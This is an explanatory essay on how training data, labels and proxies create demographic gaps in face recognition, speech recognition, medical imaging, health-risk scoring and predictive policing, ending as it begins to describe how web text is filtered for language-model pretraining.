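British police use face recognition to search the Police National Database, which has about 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces make around 25,000 searches a month, usually with images from sources such as CCTV, phones and doorbells. A trained operator and an investigating officer must check any possible match before the police act on it.

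In December 2025 the government published the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which tested Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, the algorithm behind these searches. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. This balance avoids the problem with NIST's database.

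With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so its accuracy could hardly differ between groups. But a system without a threshold also returns candidates when the person isn't in the database. The table shows how often these searches raised a false alarm at three thresholds. At the strictest threshold, 0.90, there were no false alarms, and the last column shows how often the algorithm still found people who were in the database.

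| Group | False alarms at 0.70 | False alarms at 0.80 | False alarms at 0.85 | Right person found at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 91.9% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 99.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

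The threshold therefore determines how large the gap is and whether it appears in false alarms or missed matches. At 0.80, Black women had far more false alarms than Black or white men. At 0.90 that difference disappeared, but the algorithm found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. The figures for subgroups are imprecise, since only 60 volunteers were Black women. Their false alarm rate at 0.80 has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, but even the low end of that range is well above the rate for white women.

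The laboratory did not examine Cognitec's training data. A shortage of Black faces alone would not fully explain the results, because at 0.80 Black men had fewer false alarms than Asian people of either sex. A shortage of Black women would fit the results better, but so would several other causes, such as hairstyles or make-up that lead the algorithm to rate different women as more similar.

A false alarm in this kind of search harms someone in the database, whom the police may now investigate, rather than the unknown person in the CCTV image. Which people are falsely matched depends partly on whose images the police search for, so the laboratory recalculated its results as if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as the people arrested. The next table compares each group's share of those arrests with its share of the false candidates that the algorithm ranked first, at a threshold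 of 0.70.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

With equal numbers of searches for every group, Black women had made up 37% of the false candidates and white men 4%. The National Physical Laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. That is true of the totals, but Black women's share of the false candidates is still about nine times their share of arrests, while white men's is less than half of theirs.

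Real searches may be less accurate than those in the test, because CCTV images are often poorer than the volunteers' photographs and the real database is about a hundred times as large. If this algorithm's false alarms increase with the size of the database, as they do with many algorithms, it would produce many more at any given threshold.

The Home Office reports that, at the setting police use, the algorithm found more than 99% of the people who were in the database. In the laboratory's figures, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, the range where the false alarms occurred. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

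The software was also old. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and has since reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, so the results may not apply to Cognitec's current product. The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. It says independent tests found settings at which the new algorithm has no significant differences between groups, and it planned to try the algorithm in police work in early 2026.

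### Developers' countries and the training mix

Some of the best evidence that training data matter for face recognition comes from comparing developers. *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Jonathon Phillips and colleagues, 2011) compared algorithms from Western countries with algorithms from East Asia. Under strict limits on false matches, the Western algorithms did better on white faces and the East Asian ones did better on East Asian faces. Similarly, Grother and colleagues found in 2019 that many algorithms had high false match rates for East Asian faces, but a number of those developed in China had low ones. Grother gives a later example, an algorithm that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020.

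The obvious explanation is that Chinese developers train on more Chinese faces. These results would be hard to explain if East Asian faces were just harder to tell apart. But developers in different countries may also tune and check their algorithms differently, and this evidence isn't enough to separate that effect from the effect of the training mix.

For *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), Vítor Albiero and colleagues trained 42 models on data with different proportions of men and women. Training on equal numbers did not make the models equally accurate for both sexes, and the accuracy gap was smallest when the data had more men than women. The models with the smallest gaps were not the most accurate for either sex.

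For race, Matthew Gwilliam and colleagues reported in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) that training only on African faces, or on sets with extra African faces, gave less biased results than training on balanced sets. Both studies are evidence against equal numbers from each group as a general remedy, but they do not show that the mix of faces is unimportant. If a group's faces are harder for a model to learn, it may need more than an equal share.

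Another possibility is that the model has enough examples but relies on the wrong features. Tests on the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, for example, traced lower accuracy for women partly to their more varied hairstyles.

### Speech recognition

Speech recognisers have a simpler measure of error, the word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said.

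In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the 19.8 hours of audio so that the two groups were similar in age and sex. All five systems did worse for Black speakers, with an average word error rate of 35%, compared with 19% for white speakers. The error rate was highest for Black men, at 41%.

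The interviews came from different places and covered different topics, so topic or recording conditions might have caused some of the gap. Koenecke and colleagues therefore compared identical short phrases spoken by both Black and white speakers, and the gap was just as large. This suggests that the systems had more trouble with pronunciation and rhythm than with vocabulary or grammar, most likely because they were trained on too little audio from Black speakers. But the companies' training data were secret, and matching the words doesn't rule out differences between microphones.

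Speech recognisers have changed a lot since 2020, so the figures from that year are a poor guide to current products. Many newer systems are first trained on huge amounts of audio without transcripts, which could expose them to more dialects. In *Self-Supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024), Kalvin Chang and colleagues tested four such models and found that they still made more errors on African American English than on mainstream American English. The errors increased with the number of dialect features in a sentence.

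Another 2024 paper, *Careless Whisper*, found a different fault in OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper. It invented whole phrases in about 1% of the audio segments. This happened more often with speakers who have aphasia, a language disorder, probably because their speech has longer pauses. Training on more recordings of people with aphasia might help, but so might removing silence from the audio before transcription.

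Fewer experiments have varied the makeup of the training data for speech recognition than for face recognition. Mahault Garnerin and colleagues (2021) trained the same recogniser on three datasets drawn from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, that differed only in the share of male and female voices. The share made little difference overall, and results depended more on how closely the individual speakers in the training data resembled those in the test. Audiobook readers mostly use a standard accent, so the finding may not apply to dialects, where speakers in the majority and minority groups pronounce the same words differently.

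Dialect data are becoming less scarce. In 2025 Howard University and Google announced a collection of more than 600 hours of African American English from speakers in 32 states. Researchers should now be able to vary the share of dialect speech in the training data while holding the model fixed, which auditors of commercial systems couldn't do.

### Skin images by skin tone

In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues tested three algorithms that tell malignant skin conditions from benign ones, using 656 photographs with diagnoses confirmed from tissue samples. All three did worse on dark skin. The best algorithm's AUC fell from 0.72 on the lightest skin types to 0.57 on the darkest, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance.

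When Daneshjou and colleagues trained two of the algorithms further on some of these photographs, the gap in performance between light and dark skin closed. This is direct evidence that training data can help, but the photographs also added uncommon diseases and confirmed diagnoses, so the improvement may not come only from the darker skin tones. With so few images, the result may also not hold elsewhere.

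Wrong labels could also be a cause. Dermatologists shown the same photographs were also less accurate on dark skin, and many training sets rely on dermatologists' visual judgments for labels. Adding more images with wrong diagnoses would not help a model much.

In 2021, Matthew Groh and colleagues tested the effect of skin type more directly. They labelled the skin type in 16,577 clinical images, in which the two lightest of six types were 3.6 times as common as the two darkest. When they trained models on some skin types and tested them on others, the models were most accurate on types similar to those in their training images.

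In contrast, an earlier study by Newton Kinyanjui and colleagues (2020) estimated skin tone in two public datasets and found no measurable correlation between tone and a model's accuracy. Most of the skin in both datasets was light, so the test had little power to detect poor performance on dark skin, and the researchers called for more comprehensive data. When a group is missing from a test set, the test can fail to reveal an accuracy gap caused by the group's absence from the training set.

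Better algorithms may not close the gap for patients, because the result also depends on how doctors use them. In 2024 Groh and colleagues showed images of skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors. Suggestions from an algorithm made both groups more accurate overall, but they widened the primary-care doctors' accuracy gap between light and dark skin by about 5 percentage points. The researchers had designed the algorithm to perform equally well on both.

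### Chest X-rays by sex

The two chest X-ray studies described earlier varied the share of women in the training data and reached different conclusions. Larrazabal and colleagues found worse results for whichever sex was underrepresented, while Weng and colleagues found that the mix often did not explain which sex got better results.

These results are compatible if the mix is one cause among several. Larrazabal and colleagues isolated the effect of the mix, but their design doesn't show how much of the gap in an ordinary model it causes. Weng and colleagues' results suggest that for some diseases most of the gap comes from the images or labels.

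In *Underdiagnosis Bias of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms Applied to Chest Radiographs* (2021), Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that models more often labelled sick patients as healthy when those patients were women, Black, Hispanic, under 20 or insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. Missing an illness in this way can delay treatment.

Mélanie Bernhardt, Charles Jones and Ben Glocker (2022) replied that flaws in the data could produce the same pattern. A program had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and it may have made more mistakes for some groups than for others. The groups also differ in age and in how often they are ill. If one group is healthier on average, the model tends to give its members lower scores. A single threshold will then miss more of the sick patients in that group, even if the model ranks patients equally well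 in both groups.

Glocker and colleagues tested part of this explanation in 2023 by resampling the test data so that the groups had similar ages and disease rates. The gaps in true and false positive rates shrank but did not disappear. So the test set accounted for some of the disparity measured in earlier audits, and something else, possibly the training data, accounted for the rest.

Corrections for disparities may not work at another hospital. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (2024) found that models adjusted to treat groups evenly on one set of X-rays often treated them unevenly on X-rays from elsewhere. A hospital that buys a model would therefore have to measure the disparities again on its own patients.

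### Gaps and training data compared

The table lists the main results. Only the experiments on research models changed the mix while holding the rest of the system fixed.

| System | Gap | Did anyone vary the training mix? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial gender classifiers, 2018 | 21–35% errors for darker-skinned women, under 1% for lighter-skinned men | Microsoft did, but changed its classifier too | Errors fell sharply; the contribution of the data is unknown |
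| Innovatrics face recognition, 2023 | False match rate of 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20–35 | No | Comparisons with Chinese algorithms suggest that training data matter |
| UK police face search, tested 2025 | 9.9% false alarms for Black women and 0.0% for white men, at a threshold of 0.80 | No | The gap changed with the threshold and the mix of searches |
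| Research face models, by sex | Usually less accurate for women | Yes, 42 models | Equal numbers did not give equal accuracy |
| Research face models, by race | Usually less accurate for African faces | Yes | Extra African faces gave fairer results than equal numbers |
| Five commercial speech recognisers, 2020 | Word error rate of 35% for Black speakers, 19% for white speakers | No | The gap remained for identical phrases |
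| Research speech recogniser, by sex | Small | Yes, three mixes | Little effect overall |
| Skin disease algorithms | Best AUC of 0.72 on light skin, 0.57 on dark skin | Yes, through further training on diverse images | The gap closed, but the new images also added rare diseases |
| Chest X-ray models, by sex | Differs by disease and hospital collection | Yes, in two studies | Scarcity raised errors in one; in the other the mix often did not explain the gap |

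## Past prejudice in labels and records

Wrong labels may explain some of the gaps in chest X-ray diagnosis, and changing the mix of patients would not correct those labels. Similarly, the lender's table could have no blanks and match its applicants exactly but still be wrong. Its officers recorded 120 of group B's 600 good payers as bad, which lowered the group's apparent repayment rate from 60% to 48%, and the rate would still be 48% with ten times as many records from the same officers.

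*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two hypothetical engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, so she collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague's model rates women as less suitable for a job. He also collects more data on women, but his model does not improve, because its labels are ratings that people gave to job candidates, and the new ratings have the same bias as the old ones.

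### One table, two histories

Suresh and Guttag distinguish two ways past injustice gets into data. In historical bias, the data accurately record a world that a model should not perpetuate. In 2018, for example, 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies were women. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would match that figure but might reinforce a stereotype. Google changed its results to show more women. In measurement bias, the recorded value differs from the thing it stands for, and the error differs between groups. Arrests used as a measure of crime are an example if police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others, because the same crime is then more likely to lead to an arrest in the neighbourhoods with more patrols.

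B's 48% could have arisen in either way. The officers may have misrecorded 120 people who repaid. Or they may have recorded everything correctly, but local employers had long refused to give people from B steady jobs, so 120 people who would have repaid if they had earned a steady income defaulted.

| | Officers misrecorded B | Employers mistreated B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as repaid, out of 1,000 | 480 | 480 |
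| Actually repaid | 600 | 480 |
| Likely result of lending to the same 120 people again | They repay | Many default, unless their jobs have improved |
| Possible remedy | Correct the labels | Change the loan terms, or the job market |

The two histories can produce identical tables, so no calculation on the table alone can show which one occurred. The lender would need outside evidence, such as bank statements that show who paid.

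The same distinction applies to features. Assume that people repay a loan if they earn at least 35,000 a year and default otherwise, and that an applicant from B is recorded as earning 32,000. If the lender's records understate everyone's income in B by 5,000, the applicant earns 37,000 and repays. If the records are correct but employers underpay everyone in B by 5,000, the applicant earns 32,000 and defaults. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) points out that in the second case a developer can sometimes train on the data as they are and correct the features only when using the model. The lender would then treat the applicant as earning 37,000, which is what they would earn if paid fairly, but they would still have to repay the loan from an income of 32,000.

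### What a correction has to assume

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that any method for making decisions fair depends on an assumption about how the groups really differ. They distinguish three "spaces". The construct space contains the qualities that a decision-maker would ideally use, such as an applicant's reliability with money. The observed space contains what someone has measured, such as recorded repayments, and the decision space contains the outcomes. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so a developer has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two common assumptions:

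- "What you see is what you get" means that the measurements are essentially right. For every pair of people, the difference between them in the observed space is within a small error, ε, of their true difference.
- "We're all equal" means that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the relevant qualities. The Wasserstein distance between them in the construct space is less than ε.

The second assumption can be a factual claim or a policy, and the mathematics is the same either way. A university might adopt it as a policy, accepting that applicants from poor schools are less well prepared but deciding not to hold that against them.

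Each assumption justifies a different kind of rule. If the measurements are right, a rule that treats people with similar records similarly is fair. If the groups are equal, a rule that gives them similar outcomes avoids discrimination, even if the records are distorted. Friedler and colleagues show that each rule can fail under the other assumption. Suppose the lender could rank B's applicants perfectly. If B's true repayment rate is 48%, a lender that approves 60% of the group makes 120 bad loans. If the true rate is 60%, a lender that approves only 48% refuses 120 people who would repay.

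The groups may also differ, but by less than the records show. If B's true rate is 54%, approving 60% leads to 60 bad loans, and approving 48% leaves out 60 good payers. The lender would need to know how much of the recorded gap is real.

A later paper, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), accepts that the assumptions conflict but denies that one belongs to individual fairness and the other to group fairness. Someone who trusts the records could also choose a group measure, such as whether a given score predicts the same repayment rate in both groups. This seems right, and it doesn't change the main argument. A developer who makes no correction is also assuming something, that the records are accurate.

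Outside evidence can sometimes replace part of the assumption. For example, a study of American health care could compare a label with several other measures of the same patients.

### Health cost as a label for health need

Hospitals and insurers in the United States use commercial algorithms to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs extra help from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such algorithms assess about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital to examine one widely used algorithm.

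The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, actual costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

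The patients' health was much less equal. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

Black patients had lower medical costs than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, by an average of $1,801 per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty still made it harder to get care, for example because of transport or work. They also cite evidence of mistrust and of doctors treating Black patients differently. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

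To test the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The cost model was better at finding high-cost patients (the 3% of patients it ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the other model), but on the whole the models predicted the outcomes about equally well.

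| How patients are selected | Share who are Black |
|---|---|
| All patients, for comparison | 11.9% |
| Top 3%, original algorithm | 17.7% |
| Top 3%, after simulated swaps that equalise health at the cutoff | 46.5% |
| Top 3%, new model trained on cost | 14.1% |
| Top 3%, new model trained on chronic conditions | 26.7% |
| Patients actually enrolled | 19.2% |
| Same number enrolled, by highest predicted chronic conditions | 29.2% |

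The study's best-known figure, 46.5%, came from a simulation, not a retrained model. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This required knowing how ill everyone turned out to be, so the change from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve. Doctors' judgment corrected little of the bias. Of the patients actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores.

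Using chronic conditions as the label could also understate need among people with poor access to care, because patients who rarely see a doctor are less likely to have a diagnosis on record.

The case also shows that whether a record is an accurate account of injustice or is wrong depends on what the label is for. The hospital's cost figures accurately recorded spending, but they became a biased label when the developer used them to stand for need.

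### Arrests as a label for crime

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to recommend where police should patrol. Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested an algorithm published by the vendor PredPol on drug crime in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). The algorithm divides a city into squares and treats crimes like earthquakes, which make aftershocks more likely. For each square, the predicted rate at time t is:

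μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here μ is the square's baseline rate, and the sum is over its past recorded crimes, at times t_i. θ is the expected number of further crimes each one sets off, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades. Every input is a recorded crime, so the algorithm can't distinguish a square with little crime from one with few patrols.

Lum and Isaac estimated drug use in Oakland by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics, then compared the estimates with drug arrests. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran a predictive policing algorithm on the police records and found that it would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the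 two groups' estimated rates of drug use were roughly equal.

One weakness of the comparison is that it assumes people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum's own summary, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (HRDAG, 2016), acknowledges. Another is that some drug arrests are for selling, which an estimate of the number of users doesn't measure. PredPol said in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it does not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The study therefore shows what such an algorithm does with biased records, not what PredPol's customers were doing.

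Lum and Isaac also simulated what happens when patrols affect the records. They added 20% to the recorded crimes in each square that the algorithm targeted and fed the results back into it. The predicted gap between targeted and other squares grew over the year. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain this with a simple model of one officer and two areas, here called north and south:

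1. An urn starts with one ball for each recorded crime, white for the north and black for the south.
2. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back, and send the officer to the area with that colour.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, the police add another ball of the same colour. The chance of this is the area's true crime rate.
4. The police record nothing in the other area, and the next day they draw from the updated urn.

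If both areas have the same crime rate, the records may never show it. In the urn model, where each colour represents an area, the mix of balls eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting records and chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely.

Now suppose that the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to the north and 11% of visits to the south. If x is the north's current share of the balls, the chance that the next added ball is white is:

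0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

Suppose police divide patrols between a north and a south area in proportion to the crime recorded in each. When the north gets 50% of patrols, the chance that the next recorded crime is there is 47.6%, which is the north's true share of crime. But its share of patrols doesn't settle at that level. When the share has fallen to 10%, the chance is only 9.2%, so the share tends to keep falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the south gets every patrol, although it has only slightly more crime.

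This can take a very long time. A rough calculation from the same model suggests that if the areas start level, the police would have to record tens of billions of crimes before the north's share fell to 10%. The process is faster when crime rates differ more and old records lose influence. In simulations based on Oakland, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed after every round. The area with the most recorded crime should have received 57% or 61% of patrols, depending on the comparison area, but within 1,000 days it was receiving practically all of them.

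Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because the police record them wherever the officer is. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, and both match the true crime rates, the paper's formula gives the north 46.4% of patrols in the long run, close to the correct 47.6%. Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding a larger share of the crimes that patrols find in areas that get more patrols. If the officer goes to the south 90% of the time, for example, the police discard 90% of the crimes the officer finds there. This correction removed the runaway effect in their simulations, but it relies on patrols finding crime at the true rate.

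Residents' reports can also be biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only crimes reported by victims. Districts where victims rarely reported crimes got fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their actual crime rate. This error could leave a neighbourhood with too few patrols instead of too many.

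The best field evidence comes from *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which analyzed a randomized trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day, either an algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, chose 20 small target areas for officers, who did not know which had chosen them. The racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests within the target areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but those areas also had more crime, and the number of arrests per crime was no higher.

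The trial doesn't refute the Oakland study. Its algorithm used reports of burglary and car crime, not drug arrests, and Brantingham and colleagues warn that results could be worse with arrests or crimes that police have more discretion over. The trial also compared the algorithm with analysts, who may themselves have been biased. Semsar and colleagues add that it did not examine feedback over long-term use. An article in the AI Incident Database attributes the research to PredPol's founders, who had an interest in the result.

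Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback loops in both predictive policing and the older method of sending officers to areas with high recorded crime. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some cases it sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods. So the direction of the bias depends on a city's records, and returning to older methods may not remove the bias.

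### Absent groups, wrong labels and proxies compared

Real cases like these seldom show how much harm comes from wrong labels and how much from a shortage of data. Ceccon and colleagues compared the two by deliberately damaging the training data in five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets. In one experiment they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group. In another they kept the group but changed some or all of its positive labels to negative, as the loan officers did when they recorded good payers as bad. They left the test data unchanged and trained each model ten times.

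The table gives the average gaps in true positive rate (0.01 is one percentage point) and the strength of the proxies, measured by the AUC for predicting group membership from the other features.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Proxy strength (AUC) | Original data | Group absent | 20% of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, women | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
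| Adult income, unmarried people | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Violent crime rates, communities not classed as white | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult income, women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions, people with dark skin | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, African Americans | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
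| US employment, people who are not white | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Leaving women out of the chest X-ray data raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.06, while relabelling every sick woman as healthy raised it to 0.48. Removing a group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons, both involving women. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasised underrepresentation in training data and that label bias matters more.

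Flipping labels had the largest effects where proxies were strong. A model can't lower its predictions for just one group unless the features reveal who belongs to it. If the lender's features reveal group membership perfectly, the model can learn the recorded repayment rates of 60% for A and 48% for B. If the features reveal nothing about membership, the model can learn only the pooled rate of 58.8% (5,880 out of 10,000), and the officers' errors slightly lower the predictions for everyone.

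Wrong labels can do harm even when the gap between groups is small. In the employment data, where proxies were weak, flipping labels in the disadvantaged group also lowered the true positive rate of the advantaged group. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies one by one, flipped labels had less effect on the gap, especially in the Adult data.

### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues propose that developers publish a Data Bias Profile, a short summary of a dataset with one measure for each fault. For underrepresentation, it gives the advantaged group's share minus the disadvantaged group's, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the lender. For proxies, it gives the AUC in the table above. Label bias is harder to measure without correct labels for comparison. The profile uses the "separation difference", which a developer calculates by training a model on the recorded labels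 and checking how well it ranks positives above negatives:

½ × [(AUC of A's positives against B's negatives − AUC of B's positives against A's negatives) + (AUC within A − AUC within B)]

The measure is based on the idea that wrong labels make a group's positive and negative examples harder to separate. In tests with flipped labels, it rose as expected on nearly every dataset but barely changed on COMPAS.

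However, the measure can't distinguish between the lender's two histories. A model might use only group membership and score everyone in A above everyone in B. It would then rank all of A's positives above B's negatives and none of B's positives above A's negatives, so the first difference is 1. Within each group all scores are tied, so the second difference is 0. The result is 0.5, whether the officers misrecorded B's payments or employers had mistreated people from B. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that differ. They also give no threshold for how much bias is too much.

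The measure could also miss a consistent prejudice. If the officers marked down everyone from B who was late with one instalment, a model with access to payment dates could learn that rule, and B's recorded labels might be easy to separate.

The profile may still help a developer choose a remedy. For marital status in the Adult data, it showed strong proxies and considerable label bias, and removing the feature most correlated with marital status greatly reduced the gaps. For the employment data, it showed little of either, and removing the strongest proxy had barely any effect.

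### How strong the comparison is

Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets "unbiased", but explain in a footnote that they mean only random samples of the original data with no added errors. The original labels may already be wrong. In COMPAS, for example, the label comes from records of reoffending, which depend partly on whom the police arrest. The experiments show the effect of adding errors to the existing labels, but not how biased those labels already were.

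Wrong test labels can make a growing gap appear to shrink. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes this "biased ruler effect" in models that outline parts of an image. When label corruption in one dataset of faces was raised from 50% to 75%, the gap fell from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against clean labels.

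Most of the datasets Ceccon and colleagues used are tables, and some are small. The German credit data cover 1,000 people, so a test set of 100 has about 19 people aged 25 or under, about 11 of them good payers. The gap in the original data was 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.13 between runs. Noise this large could easily hide a harmful effect of leaving young people out.

The two extremes also differ in severity. A lender with no records from B would apply what it learned from A, which works well if the same signs predict repayment in both groups. If every good payer from B were relabelled as bad, the lender would have 1,000 records showing that nobody from B repays. The second unsurprisingly does more damage, particularly to the true positive rate, because that rate is measured on the good payers, whose labels were flipped.

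The comparison is more persuasive at less extreme levels. Flipping 20% of the group's positive labels, the same share that the loan officers got wrong, produced a larger average gap than removing 80% of the group in seven of eight cases and tied in the other. For women in the chest X-ray data, the gap was 0.09 with flipped labels and 0.03 with removal. Some of the differences are within the noise, but the pattern suggests that these models were more sensitive to wrong labels than to having few examples from the group. These results don't show which fault is more common in practice.

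The most provocative claim is that when 20% of a group's positive labels are wrong, it can be better to leave the group out of the training data. Omission gave a smaller average gap than inclusion in six of the eight comparisons, but in most of those six the difference was smaller than one standard deviation, for example 0.01 ± 0.08 for women in the Adult data and 0.09 ± 0.17 for young people in the German data. Only marital status showed a clear difference, 0.13 ± 0.06, and omission also narrowed that gap with the original labels. For the chest X-rays, omission made the gap slightly wider.

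Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. They suggest reserving scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing, and considering several possible labels before training a model. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, compared cost with chronic conditions. Similarly, the lender could compare its officers' verdicts with payment records.

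## Text filtering and prejudice in language models

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word of a passage. The next word serves as the label, so nobody has to label the examples as loan officers did for the lender. Whoever selects the text therefore decides what the model learns to imitate. In the next stage, post-training, developers use much smaller sets of written examples and human ratings to turn the model into an assistant.

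### From web page to training data

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes snapshots of the web. As Ziems and colleagues point out, many of the people who wrote it don't know that developers use it. Much of a snapshot is useless or worse, such as duplicated privacy policies, stray computer code, pornography and hate speech. Developers clean it in several steps, though the order and details vary:

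1. Language identification: a small program estimates the probability that a page is in English, and developers discard pages below a cutoff. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, list cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.99 for well-known datasets.
2. Deduplication: developers remove repeated copies of the same text.
3. Simple rules: developers drop pages that are very short or repetitive, have too many symbols, or lack common words such as "the" and "of".
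4. Blocklists: developers drop every page that contains a listed word, whatever the context. The list used for C4, a popular collection of web text, consists mainly of sexual terms.
5. Quality classifiers: a model scores the remaining pages, and developers keep mostly those with high scores.

### How a quality classifier works

OpenAI used an influential early classifier to select text for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description. Their examples of good text came in equal amounts from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and OpenWebText, which contains web pages linked to in popular Reddit posts. Their contrasting examples were a random sample of Common Crawl. They trained a simple model to distinguish the two groups by the words and phrases in each text, and it was right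 92% of the time. The model scores a new page by estimating the probability that it belongs with the good examples.

Nobody reads a page and decides whether it is good. "Quality" here means resemblance to the reference set, which is the collection of good examples that the developer chose. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score that an ideal classifier would assign to a page x:

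score(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

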